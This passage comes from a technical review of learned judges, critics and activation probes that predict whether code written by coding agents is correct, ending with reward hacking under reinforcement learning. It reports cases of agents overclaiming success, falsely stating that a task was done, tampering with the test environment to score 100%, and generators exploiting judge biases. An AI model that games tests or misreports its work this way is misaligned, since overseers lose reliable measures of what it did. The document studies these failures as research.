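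They argue that the patch alone determines whether an attempt is correct, so a judge that does worse without the trajectory must be relying on something else, such as the agent's thoughts. The table supports the claim that the judge relies on something besides the patch much better than the claim that it relies on the thoughts. Removing the thoughts lowered the judge's result by 1.4 percentage points, or seven issues out of 500. Removing everything else except the patch lowered it by another 3.8 points. The judge that wasn't given the thoughts still gained 7.0 points over a single attempt, compared with 8.4 for the full judge.

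Unlike the patch-only judge, that judge still had the agent's commands and the tool outputs, which include the code around the change, error messages and the results of any tests the agent ran. A careful human reviewer would also do worse without this information. The patch alone doesn't fully determine correctness, because the same patch can be right in one project and wrong in another.

The full judge may still use the agent's thoughts more than the small drop from removing them suggests. Agents usually report what their tools have just shown, so a judge that loses one source may learn much the same thing from the other. Other rows in the draft table fit this explanation. The judge's choices solved 43.2% of issues without the tool outputs and 42.2% without anything the agent wrote. Either source alone was about as good as both together, and the judge did much worse only when it lost both.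 Jain and colleagues dropped these rows from the published version, and differences of a point or less could easily be chance, so the rows are only weak evidence.

The accuracy column is harder to interpret because we need to know what share of the judged attempts were correct. If it covers the same attempts, of which about a third were correct, a judge that always answered NO would score about 66%. The patch-only judge, at 68%, would beat that by only two points, and the full judge by six. If the column instead covers equal numbers of successes and failures, always answering NO would score 50%, and 68% would be a respectable result.

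Jain and colleagues also examined the judge's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model produces the next one. In one case, the judge had accepted a wrong patch for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. They slid a window along the agent's trajectory and averaged the attention weights inside it when the judge answered YES. The two windows with the highest averages both contained the agent's own remarks. One was a list of achievements that included "Ensured edge cases are handled", and the other began "Great! The fix works."

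This shows that the agent's confidence could have misled the judge, but not that it did. It is a single example, and attention weights don't measure how much a passage changed the answer. The judge might attend to similar summaries when it correctly accepts a good patch or rejects a bad one. The paper's appendix shows more passages from this trajectory, including a script's output of "SUCCESS" for two algebraic groups. As in the `largest` example, the agent based its optimism on real runs that missed the bug. A more direct test would delete the optimistic sentences or replace them with doubtful ones, keep the patch and tool outputs the same, and measure how much the score changes.

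A judge that relies on the agent's remarks may be using real evidence, depending on the agent. Suppose a third of attempts are correct, and an agent announces success after 95% of its correct attempts and 50% of its wrong ones. Its announcement raises the chance that the patch is correct from 33% to 49%. If another agent announces success every time, its announcements provide no evidence, and a judge that learned from the first agent will overrate the second agent's patches. Relying on the agent's remarks can therefore work well on one benchmark but fail when the agent changes, which is one reason to train on attempts by several agents.

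### Combining the judge with tests

Running the code is the obvious remedy when a judge relies too heavily on the agent's account. Since a new issue has no tests for its fix, Jain and colleagues trained a second agent to explore the project and write them. They also ran the project's existing tests to filter out patches that broke something else. Choosing patches by tests alone solved 43.7% of issues, about the same as the 42.8% solved by using the judge alone.

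Together they did much better, at 51.0%. The combined method keeps the n patches that the judge scores highest and gives each of these

hybrid score = number of generated tests passed + judge's score

The judge's score lies between 0 and 1, so when it is added to the number of tests passed, it can't outweigh a single test. Suppose four patches have judge scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 and pass 7, 7, 4 and 9 tests. With n = 3, the method discards the last patch because it has the lowest judge score, even though it passes the most tests. The first two tie on tests, so the first wins on its higher judge score, with a total of 7.9 to 7.8.

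Discarding a patch that passes the most tests can make sense because many of the generated tests are poor. Some pass on the original, buggy code, and others fail on the developer's fix because the test itself is wrong. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the tests distinguished the best correct patch from the best incorrect one, so ties are common. Jain and colleagues call a test toxic if some incorrect patch passes it and no correct one does. Toxic tests are rare overall, but they make up as much as 10% of the tests for some issues. Removing the judge's first filter lowered the result only from 51.0% to 49.8%, so the judge helps mainly by breaking ties.

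The gain of seven to eight points shows that the judge and the tests make different mistakes, but not that the judge understands the patch. When most of the tests can't separate the leading candidates, any signal somewhat better than chance will help, including one based on how the agent behaved.

### More data and longer inputs

SWE-RM, a judge that Shum and colleagues released in December 2025, suggests that many faults of the earlier judges came from too little data and too short an input. It is the same kind of yes/no judge, built on a model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time. They trained it on about 100,000 trajectories from around 170 projects, while Pan and colleagues had 2,636 from 11. When SWE-RM chose from 32 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash at each issue, the share of issues solved rose to 62.0%, from 51.6% with a single attempt.

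With fewer than 5,000 training examples, results could get worse when there were more candidates to choose from, as happened with the mathematics verifiers of Cobbe and colleagues. Adding examples beyond about 25,000 improved selection little, but calibration kept improving.

Training on attempts from more than one agent had a less consistent effect. Shum and colleagues compared judges trained on attempts by the agent being judged, on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4, or on both. For Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the mixture was best on every measure, with 59.6% of issues solved compared with 58.6% and 58.2%. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max, the mixture gave the best AUC but the fewest issues solved, at 70.2% compared with 71.0% and 70.6%. The differences in solve rate amount to a few issues each, so the evidence for mixing comes mostly from AUC.

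Length turned out to matter a great deal. Earlier judges could read about 32,000 tokens, and agents' trajectories had outgrown them.

| Longest input the judge can read | Trajectories it can score | Issues solved, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

These attempts appear to come from Qwen3-Coder-Max, which solves 67.0% of issues in one try. If so, a judge limited to 32,000 tokens barely improved on that rate, because it couldn't score seven out of eight attempts.

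This complicates the comparison with the judge from SWE-Gym. When Shum and colleagues tested that judge on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the attempts it chose solved 51.2% of issues, slightly fewer than a single attempt did. SWE-RM's lead of almost 11 points may come largely from being able to read the attempts at all.

Yet the two judges had nearly the same AUC on these attempts, 0.776 for the older one and 0.783 for SWE-RM. A third judge, from the DeepSWE project, had a lower AUC than either, 0.758, but chose better than the older one, at 53.2%. This AUC is pooled across issues, so the older judge may have been good at recognising hard issues but poor at telling apart two attempts at the same issue. The older judge's calibration error was also more than four times SWE-RM's (0.223 compared with 0.051), but that can't explain the gap in selection.

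None of this shows how much SWE-RM relies on the code and how much on the agent's behaviour. The judge receives the trajectory and the patch together, and a larger and more varied training set would help it evaluate both. Someone would have to repeat Jain and colleagues' removal experiment with SWE-RM to find out which improved.

### The OpenHands critics

OpenHands is an open-source coding agent that several of these teams used to produce their trajectories. Its developers have published two judges of their own, which they call critics. The first, which Wang (2025), in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, describes, scores every step of an attempt instead of only the end. The last step gets a target of 1 if all tests pass and 0 otherwise, and each earlier step gets 0.99 times the target of the step after it:

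r_t = 0.99 × r_(t+1)

A step that comes 50 steps before the end of a successful attempt has a target of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. Every step of a failed attempt has a target of 0. These targets were meant to teach the judge which actions contribute to success. But each target depends only on the attempt's result and the number of steps left, so a useful step and a pointless one in the same position get the same target. The judge can learn to tell them apart only by comparing many attempts.

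This 32-billion-parameter judge raised the share of issues solved from 60.6% to 66.4% with five attempts. Wang hoped that, with enough data, such a judge would generalise to software work beyond the benchmark.

In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on 4,238 SWE-Gym trajectories and their test results. They then applied it to sessions in which real users had worked with OpenHands. The judge had an AUC of 0.48 for predicting whether a project would merge the resulting changes, and 0.45 for predicting whether the agent's code would survive into the merged version. Both are slightly worse than guessing, so training on test results did not enable the judge to predict either outcome. This doesn't prove that it misjudged the code, because users can discard working code when they change their minds.

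The judge also failed on SWE-bench Verified, where the labels were the same kind as in training. Wang and colleagues collected eight attempts per issue, four from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four from Claude Opus 4.5, and looked at the 148 issues on which some attempts passed and others failed. The judge's choices solved 45.6% of these issues, compared with 57.9% for random picks, even though its pooled AUC was 0.59, slightly above the chance level of 0.5.

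Its results with two attempts show how misleading that AUC is. Random choice solved 57.8% of the issues and the judge solved 49.2%, a loss of 8.6 points. The choice only matters when one attempt passes and the other fails. If Wang and colleagues drew the pairs evenly from the eight attempts, at most 57% of pairs are mixed in this way, which happens when four of the eight pass. To lose 8.6 points on those pairs, the judge must have preferred the correct attempt no more than 35% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance.

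A judge that could not tell correct code from incorrect code would score at chance. This one scored below chance, so it must have favoured some feature associated with failure, most likely the style of one of the two models. Results from other judges in the same experiments support this explanation. One that learned to predict the surviving share of the code beat random by 1.8 points on attempts by Sonnet alone and by 0.4 points on attempts by Opus alone, but fell 12.3 points below random on the mixture. That is hard to explain unless it favoured attempts by the weaker model.

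The same explanation may account for much of the success of the judge that Wang and colleagues recommend. They added about 150,000 pieces of work from real sessions, only 3% of which were labeled for code survival. To use the rest, they had OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, mark each one for 24 features, such as skipping tests, repeating failed actions or provoking a frustrated reply from the user. The new judge learned to predict both these marks and success. When it chose among eight attempts at each issue, its choices solved 73.8% of the mixed issues, 15.9 percentage points more than random choice.

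With four attempts by a single model, it gained only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. Part of the difference may come from having more candidates, and part from choosing between the models. The random result, 57.9%, is the average of the two models' success rates on these issues. If the weaker model solved 45.6%, which was the worst judge's score, the stronger one solved 70.2%. Under that assumption, the table compares the judges with two simple rules, each of which picks a model whenever it can and otherwise picks at random.

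| Attempts to choose from | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge trained on SWE-Gym test results | 49.2% | 44.2% | 45.6% |
| Always the weaker model | 51% | 46% | 46% |
| Random choice | 57.8% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Always the stronger model | 65% | 70% | 70% |
| Judge with session data and behaviour marks | 66.7% | 72.6% | 73.8% |

Both judges score close to a rule that looks only at which model wrote the attempt, although the better judge beats it by two to four points. This comparison relies on assumed success rates, which may be wrong. Wang and colleagues conclude that learning the behaviour marks makes a judge work across models. The gains within each model support this conclusion but are far smaller than 15.9 points.

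*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) compares a judge's choices with always taking the same model's attempt. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among one attempt each by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 on every issue in SWE-bench Verified. Its choices solved 78.2% of the issues, while the three models averaged 76.1% and a perfect selector would have reached 84.4%. Always taking the attempt by Opus would have solved 76.8%, so the judge solved seven more issues than that rule, a difference of 1.4 points.

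An agent's behaviour helps predict whether its attempt will pass the tests. On the two benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found that attempts with an incomplete implementation, too little testing, too little debugging or too little analysis were 15 to 21 percentage points less likely to pass. A judge can learn to recognise an agent that skipped its tests much more easily than it can learn to find the bug those tests would have caught. A judge that relies on signs of carelessness will do badly when a diligent agent has misunderstood the issue, even if it does well with careless agents.

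OpenHands (2026) also promotes using the judge to stop as soon as an attempt scores above 0.5. This took 1.35 attempts on average instead of eight and solved 17.7 percentage points more of the mixed issues than random choice. But the judge trained only on SWE-Gym also gained 12.9 points with early stopping, even though it did worse than random when choosing among eight attempts. These last two results are hard to reconcile, so the early-stopping figures are poor evidence that a judge can assess code.

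### Keeping the agent's account from the judge

Because of the finding about agents' thoughts, Raghavendra and colleagues hid the trajectory from every judge they tested. Their simplest judge, GPT-5 without fine-tuning, read only the issue and the patch. When it chose among 16 attempts by a Qwen3-Coder agent, its choices solved 50.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 39.6% for random choice and 65.6% for a perfect selector. That is 41% of the possible gain over random choice, whereas the patch-only judge of Jain and colleagues achieved about 11%.

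The agents and the number of attempts differ, but the gap suggests that a patch contains much more usable evidence than a 14-billion-parameter judge could find in a single pass. GPT-5 is a far stronger model and can reason before giving its verdict. It may also remember some of the developers' fixes.

Hiding the trajectory also hides the surrounding code, so Raghavendra and colleagues supplied that context through a checklist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the project before seeing any patch and wrote a checklist for the issue, with each item weighted from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then marked each patch against the checklist, and the patch's score was the weighted share of items it met. Choosing patches by this score solved 54.2% of issues, which was 56% of the possible gain. A judge can therefore have the context that a trajectory provides without reading the agent's opinion of its work.

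Other recent judges gather the context themselves. *Dockerless* (2026) describes one that generates questions about the project and explores it before judging a patch. The researchers trained it on similar investigations by a stronger model, keeping only those whose verdict matched the execution label. This filter checks only the verdict, so it also keeps investigations that reached the right verdict by luck, although the paper maintains that the training teaches sound reasoning rather than "lucky matches". Like the model of Sun and colleagues, the judge is also given the developer's own fix, so it can compare the patch with a known answer.

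Keeping the trajectory makes sense in some cases. *SWE-Critix* (2026) points out that a judge that sees only the outcome can't detect undesirable behaviour along the way, and it trains a judge to read the whole trajectory and justify its verdict. If an agent deleted a failing test and then restored it, the patch wouldn't show either change.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, propose a rule for using both kinds of evidence. Their system writes programs to check agents' tasks, and when the final state of the environment can settle a question, the trajectory cannot override it. For example, if an agent writes "the booking is canceled" without cancelling it, only the database shows that the booking still exists. They also describe an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified without solving a single task, because the tests ran in an environment that the agent could modify.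 A judge trained on execution labels from such an attempt would learn to count tampering as success.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) checks the agent's claims instead of hiding them. The agent submits claims as it works, and a second system tries to refute each one and sends back any counterexample. If the agent tries to finish before its final claim has passed, it is sent back to work, up to three times. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the agent solved 16 tasks only with this help and 6 only without it. In the `largest` example, the claim that the edge cases work would be the most useful sentence in the trajectory, because it would lead the checker to try [-4, -2].

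## What the internal activations of models reveal about correctness

When a language model processes a program, each layer computes a list of a few thousand numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations, or hidden states. Researchers can record them and test what information they contain, regardless of what the model then answers about whether the code is correct.

The usual tool is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes the activations h from one layer at one token, often the last. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

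P(program passes) = σ( w · h + b )

Training on execution labels adjusts only the probe's weights w and constant b, and leaves the language model unchanged. A weighted sum can't follow a loop or compare code with a task description. So if a probe recognises passing programs for problems outside its training data, the language model must already have done most of the computation needed to distinguish them from failing ones.

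Like a linear probe, a scalar reward model ends in a weighted sum of activations, taken at the last token, but training it also changes the network that produces those activations. A probe on an ordinary model therefore gives a rough idea of the information a judge starts with. If the activations already represent correctness, the model may only need to learn to use that information in its score, which would help explain how a judge can learn from as little as one bit per program.

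### Which signals hold up on new data

Campos and colleagues compared several such signals when the programming language or the benchmark changed. They used two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, without fine-tuning either as a judge. Each model wrote ten programs per problem and then judged them with a single-token Yes or No, without reasoning. The verdicts were mediocre, with an average accuracy on correct and incorrect programs of 57% to 74%.

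The problems came from LiveCodeBench and from BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks that use software libraries. To test a change of language, the researchers used the same collection of contest problems in Python, C++ and Java, and kept the test problems out of training in every language. They compared six predictors, which fall into four families:

- The model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its answer. This needs no training on labels.
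- The similarity of its activations across several attempts at one problem.
- Its activations when it judges a program. One predictor is a linear probe, and another finds the main direction in which passing and failing programs differ.
- A six-dimensional part of the activations that controls its answer. One predictor is a probe that reads only this part. The other inserts it into 16 other runs and measures how consistently their answers follow.

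To find the part of the activations that controls the model's answer, the researchers copied a few dimensions from the model's run on one program into its run on another. They adjusted which dimensions they copied until the second run gave the answer for the first program.

They also distinguished predicting whether a program is correct from predicting whether the model's verdict on it is correct. Suppose the model answers No to the earlier `largest` program. That verdict is right because the program fails on negative numbers, so a predictor of program correctness should give a low score and a predictor of verdict correctness a high one. The table shows the AUC of three predictors for Qwen3-Coder.

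| Target | Predictor | Same language | New language | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.650 | 0.815 |
| Program | Linear probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.656 | 0.697 |
| Program | Probe on controlling part | 0.861 | 0.810 | 0.642 | 0.815 |
| Verdict | Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.552 | 0.669 |
| Verdict | Linear probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.480 | 0.516 |
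| Verdict | Probe on controlling part | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.695 |

The linear probe was the best predictor of program correctness in a familiar language, but it lost most of its lead in a new one. The model's own confidence started lower but declined least across languages. It also predicted correctness on LiveCodeBench better than a linear probe trained on BigCodeBench. Predicting the verdict was even harder, and a linear probe trained on one benchmark did about as well as guessing on the other. The probe on the controlling part beat guessing only when trained on BigCodeBench and tested on LiveCodeBench, where it was only slightly better than confidence.

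The controlling part was the most robust predictor for Qwen3-Coder's verdicts in a new language, 0.042 ahead of the best predictor from the other families. That advantage did not extend to gpt-oss. For that model, the linear probe's AUC for program correctness fell from 0.859 to 0.693 in a new language, about the same as the 0.691 for confidence. So most of what the probe had added to the model's own answer was specific to the language it was trained on.

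### Reading the problem instead of the program

These AUCs are pooled across problems, so a predictor can raise them by recognising hard problems. Campos and colleagues measured how much this mattered by training probes at three points: after the model had read the question about a finished program, at the last token of the code as the model wrote it, and at the last token of the prompt, before any code existed.

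| Model | What the probe reads | All pairs | Same problem | Same problem, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Activations when judging | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.540 |
| Qwen3-Coder | End of the code | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.627 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Prompt only | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.531 |
| gpt-oss | Activations when judging | 0.851 | 0.772 | 0.609 |
| gpt-oss | End of the code | 0.864 | 0.781 | 0.623 |
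| gpt-oss | Prompt only | 0.720 | 0.524 | 0.478 |

For Qwen3-Coder, a probe with access only to the problem did as well on all pairs as one with access to the program. When comparing two programs for the same problem, neither this probe nor the one on the judging activations did much better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.514 and 0.553.

The gpt-oss results are better evidence that activations can carry information about a particular program. The probe on the judging activations correctly ranked 77% of pairs of programs the model had written for the same problem. But its advantage over guessing fell by more than half when the programming language changed. The drop should have been much smaller if the probe were using a general representation of correctness. Fine-tuning may do better. CodeScaler, the scalar judge trained only on Python, ranked C++ and Java programs for the same problem about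 as well as Python ones, although the models and tests differ too much for a close comparison with the probe.

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) also predicted success from the prompt alone. Qwen3-4B attempted 444 LiveCodeBench tasks once each and solved 40% of them. A probe on the 2,560 activations at the last token of the prompt predicted which tasks it would solve with an AUC of 0.881. Longer prompts may describe harder tasks, so Di Cicco fitted a straight line relating each activation to prompt length and subtracted it. The AUC fell only to 0.842, whereas prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657.

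The probe in that paper is applied before the model has written any code, although the title suggests that the model's activations represent the correctness of its code. The probe could be detecting how hard the problem is for this model, or what kind of problem it is. Removing the effect of length doesn't rule out either explanation.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used a more demanding baseline, a predictor based on how often each word appears in the prompt. They predicted whether a model would solve a LiveCodeBench problem at least once in five attempts:

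| Model | Linear probe | Word counts | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

A predictor based on word counts came close to the probe for two models and beat it for the third. This predictor has no information about the model's plans for a solution, so recognising the type of problem is enough to achieve most of the probes' performance. Subtracting word counts instead of length from Di Cicco's activations might leave a much weaker signal.

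The rest may be how difficult a problem is for the particular model. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that probes on gpt-oss-20b predicted its failures on a set of competition mathematics problems better than difficulty ratings based on students' results did.

### Pairs of programs for the same task

Comparing correct and incorrect programs for the same task can keep task difficulty out of the training signal. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the incorrect program's activations from the correct program's for each of many tasks, then takes the main direction in which these differences vary. A new program scores higher the further its activations lie along that direction.

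Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had to find the one correct program among four. When the pairs came from the same benchmark as the test, the method succeeded 41% to 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It also did better than asking the models how confident they were.

However, the correct program was always the benchmark's reference solution, while other language models had written the three wrong ones. On BigCodeBench, choosing the program to which a model assigned the highest probability was right only 5% to 6% of the time, far below the 25% expected by chance. The reference solutions must therefore look different from the model-written programs, and a direction in the activations that separates the two would score well without representing correctness.

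The same researchers also used their method to rank programs that the tested models had written themselves, which removes this shortcut. On BigCodeBench, the best version of the method solved 51.1% more tasks on average than a single direct attempt. Choosing randomly among the samples solved 32.5% more than a single direct attempt, so the method solved roughly 14% more tasks than random selection.

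In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) found that the result depends heavily on how one extracts the direction. With the best method for BigCodeBench, which averaged the activations over the whole program, the choice was correct 71% to 77% of the time. But for Mistral-7B, the method's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 36.3% when the researchers extracted the direction from a set of basic Python exercises instead.

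They also tried to isolate the bug by making small edits to reference solutions, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and keeping the 27,928 edited BigCodeBench programs that failed their tests. A direction based on pairs of reference and edited programs separated new pairs of the same kind well, but it did not work for choosing among the original four programs.

Success on one test did not transfer to the other, which weakens the case for a single internal sense of correctness. However, a flaw in either test could explain this result. An automatic edit can leave odd code, such as a condition that reads `if True`, so the direction may track how unnatural a program looks. The original test may reward recognising reference solutions.

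### Probes on individual tokens and lines

*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026), a master's thesis, trained classifiers on activations at different points in a model's response. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, the AUC was 0.863 at the first token of the response, 0.880 at the first token of the code and 0.903 at the last. The AUC was only 0.04 higher after the model had written the whole program than before it started. A network that read the activations at every code token had an AUC of 0.890, slightly below that of the best single token.

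These classifiers transferred to another benchmark with some loss. Those trained on BigCodeBench had an AUC of 0.824 on LiveCodeBench. Those trained on LiveCodeBench had an AUC of 0.648 on BigCodeBench, compared with 0.684 for classifiers trained on BigCodeBench itself. Because all of these figures are pooled, problem difficulty could account for much of the transfer.

Klassert's experiment on faulty lines avoids that problem because it compares lines within one program. It used only incorrect programs and counted a line as faulty if an automatic repair had changed it. For Qwen3-Coder, the three lines with the highest scores included a faulty one in 81% of programs, compared with 59% for three random lines. For gpt-oss, the figures were 71% and 38%.

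Neither difficulty nor authorship can explain this result, so it's some of the better evidence that activations contain information about particular errors. Line length might still explain part of it. A line's score was that of its highest-scoring token, so long lines had more chances to score highly, and repairs may also be more likely to change long lines. Choosing the three longest lines would have been a better baseline than choosing at random.

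### Activations of coding agents

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) applied probes to agents that edit real projects. They recorded 22,714 attempts by two models at tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, and ran the tests after every edit. Their probes predicted whether the current code passed all its tests, with an AUC of up to 0.83. When they trained the probes on shuffled labels, the AUC fell to 0.50.

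The probes also worked on the other benchmark without retraining. Their AUC for predicting whether the code passed all its tests, or at least more than at the start, ranged from 0.63 to 0.78, which was 0.04 to 0.09 lower than on the benchmark they were trained on. The comparison with shuffled labels rules out that the probes were just fitting noise, but not that they recognised easy issues or detected a successful test run in the agent's recent output. Silva and colleagues do not report how well the probes compare attempts at the same issue.

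Their most surprising claim is that the activations predict the results of future edits about 25 steps ahead. For one model on SWE-Bench Pro, the AUC was about 0.82 for the current code, 0.65 for the code 25 steps later and 0.60 for the code 50 steps later. Some of this may not require foresight. The median attempt had 52 steps but only two edits, so the code several steps later is often unchanged and has the same label. An easy issue also stays easy throughout the attempt, which could explain why the AUC levels off above 0.5. A fairer test would include only cases in which an edit changes the test result, and compare attempts at the same issue.

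### Whether the model uses the information

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Silva and colleagues make this point about their own probes: "Decodability is not causality." For example, the activations of a judge presumably also reveal how long a program is, but that doesn't prove that length affects the verdict.

In Campos and colleagues' copying experiment, copying the six-dimensional part from one run to another produced the intended answer 91% to 95% of the time in some layers of gpt-oss, so that part could control the verdict. But in a new language, a probe on the same part predicted whether the verdict was right with an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.58, no better than probes on randomly chosen dimensions.

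Some evidence also suggests that gpt-oss's activations contain information about correctness that its answers don't use. In a familiar language, the model's probability of answering Yes had an AUC of 0.696 for program correctness, while a probe on its activations reached 0.859. Letting the model reason for about 1,100 tokens raised the AUC of its answer only from 0.68 to 0.73 on a smaller sample. Fine-tuning might therefore improve the model's verdicts by training it to use this information, though the loss in new languages suggests that the information is partly language-specific.

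A probe trained to detect whether an answer is correct may instead detect whether the model judges it correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this with mathematics and film questions, not code. Four models answered the questions and then judged their own answers. Lu compared correct answers that the model rejected with wrong answers that it endorsed. A direction in the model's activations based only on correctness labels should rank the correct answers higher. When Lu took the direction from one subject and tested it on the other, it tended to rank the wrong answers higher for all four models, with AUCs between 0.567 and 0.874 for that reversed order.

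If the same happens with code, training on execution labels could make a model's verdicts reflect its existing assessment more clearly without helping it detect the bugs it misses. Ordinary test data would hardly reveal this, because that assessment is usually correct.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction by changing the activations along it. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) describes such an experiment on six diffusion models, which write code by refining a whole draft instead of adding one token at a time. Probes detected information related to correctness in all six, but did not consistently outperform the models' confidence. Pushing the activations towards "correct" did not reliably improve the code.

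None of these teams probed a judge fine-tuned on execution labels. Researchers could train one probe on the model before fine-tuning and another after, then compare how well the two rank programs that one generator wrote for the same problem. They could also remove the direction that the second probe relies on and check whether the judge's verdicts get worse. If fine-tuning had only taught the judge to express what the model already represented, the two probes would rank programs about equally well, and removing the direction would make the verdicts much worse.

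## What happens when a model is trained against the judge

In reinforcement learning, each round of training uses the judge's scores to change the generator that writes the next programs. If the judge overrates some kind of wrong program and the generator writes one by chance, training will make that kind more common. This can't happen when the judge only picks the best of eight programs, because those programs have already been written.

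Training also searches many more programs. Zhu and colleagues trained their generators for 250 steps, with eight programs for each of 128 problems per step, so the judge scored about 256,000 programs. That many programs from a generator that is adapting to the scores will probably include one that exposes a shortcut, even if eight candidates do not.

Reward hacking occurs when a generator raises its reward while getting worse at the real task. Detecting it takes a second measure that is not used in training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model against deliberately flawed checkers and also scored every attempt with an exact checker, so the researchers could see the two scores diverge. For code, a separate set of tests can serve as the second measure, although tests miss bugs too.

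### One cycle with a judge that prefers longer code

Most of the experiments below compare programs written for the same problem. The generator writes a group of them, and training converts each program's reward R into an advantage:

advantage = ( R − average reward in the group ) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Problem difficulty cancels out of the advantage, so the generator learns nothing from a judge whose scores reflect only how easy the problem is.

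Suppose a judge gives 4 points to a correct program and adds 0.1 points per line, and the generator's programs are 10 to 30 lines long. Correct programs then score between 5 and 7 and wrong ones between 1 and 3. The judge ranks every correct program above every wrong one, so its AUC is a perfect 1.0. Here is one group:

| Program | Lines | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 5.0 | 0.65 |
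| Correct | 20 | 6.0 | 1.17 |
| Wrong | 10 | 1.0 | −1.43 |
| Wrong | 30 | 3.0 | −0.39 |

The update favours both correct programs, but the longer one more. On a harder problem, all four programs might be wrong, with 10, 15, 20 and 30 lines. Tests would give each a reward of 0, and the generator would learn nothing. The judge's scores are 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0, and the advantages are −1.18, −0.51, 0.17 and 1.52. Because the formula divides by the spread within the group, the longest wrong program gets a larger advantage than any correct program got in the first group. Four correct programs of the same lengths would get the same advantages, so length alone also determines the advantages on problems that the generator always solves.

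After many such updates, the programs might have 20 to 80 lines. A wrong program with 80 lines now scores 8 and a correct one with 20 lines scores 6, so training can favour wrong programs over correct ones. The judge's scores keep rising while the pass rate falls. The judge hasn't changed, and its AUC on the original programs is still 1.0.

### CodeScaler, AceCodeRM and SkyworkRM as rewards

Zhu and colleagues trained a generator on the 24,000 DeepCoder problems with each of their three scalar judges as the only reward, and compared the results with those from training on the problems' real tests. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over LiveCodeBench, CodeContests, MBPP and CodeForces.

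| Reward | 8-billion-parameter generator | 14-billion-parameter generator |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.0 | 31.8 |
| SkyworkRM | 29.3 | 35.1 |
| AceCodeRM | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| Real tests | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| CodeScaler | 38.6 | 43.4 |

CodeScaler did better than the tests that had supplied its labels. The other two judges did worse than the tests but still improved the generator.

A judge's skill at choosing programs did not predict how well it worked as a reward. AceCodeRM was slightly worse than SkyworkRM at best-of-8 selection but almost four points better as a reward. The smallest CodeScaler (1.7 billion parameters) was three points worse than SkyworkRM (8 billion) at selection, yet a generator trained with it solved 35.4% of problems, six points more than with SkyworkRM. Every judge trained on execution labels was a better reward than SkyworkRM, the general-purpose judge. The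 labels may have weakened a preference for elaborate answers, as CodeScaler's results on RM-Bench suggest. Such a preference does limited harm when the judge picks from eight candidates, but much more when a generator can learn to exploit it.

The DeepCoder comparison is unusually favourable to CodeScaler, because CodeScaler may have memorized labelled solutions to the same problems. Memorization can't explain all of its advantage, since it also beat the tests on two synthetic collections, KodCode and rStarCoder, by 0.6 to 2.2 points on average. But models wrote those tests, which made them easier to beat. The smaller generator scored 37.0% with DeepCoder's real tests, higher than the 35.3% and 36.1% it scored with CodeScaler on the synthetic collections.

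Judges are attractive mainly because they can score problems without tests. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write 20,000 new problems, added them to DeepCoder's, and trained the 8-billion-parameter generator again. With CodeScaler as the judge, the generator reached 39.6%, one point more than before. With AceCodeRM, its performance declined continuously during training, and the reported result was 32.4%. That is still above the starting model's score, so the generator must have improved before it declined.

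With SkyworkRM, training collapsed. Responses became extremely long and the judge's scores fell rapidly, so Zhu and colleagues report the best result from before the collapse, 31.0%. If the judge had been rewarding length, its scores should have risen. The responses may have reached the 16,384-token limit before the program was complete. The training method could also have contributed; Kadam cites work showing that the group formula itself tends to lengthen responses, especially incorrect ones. SkyworkRM could not keep training stable, but the collapse doesn't show whether a shortcut was responsible, or which one.

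### The guards around the judge

Zhu and colleagues did not let CodeScaler score whatever the generator wrote. They added two guards:

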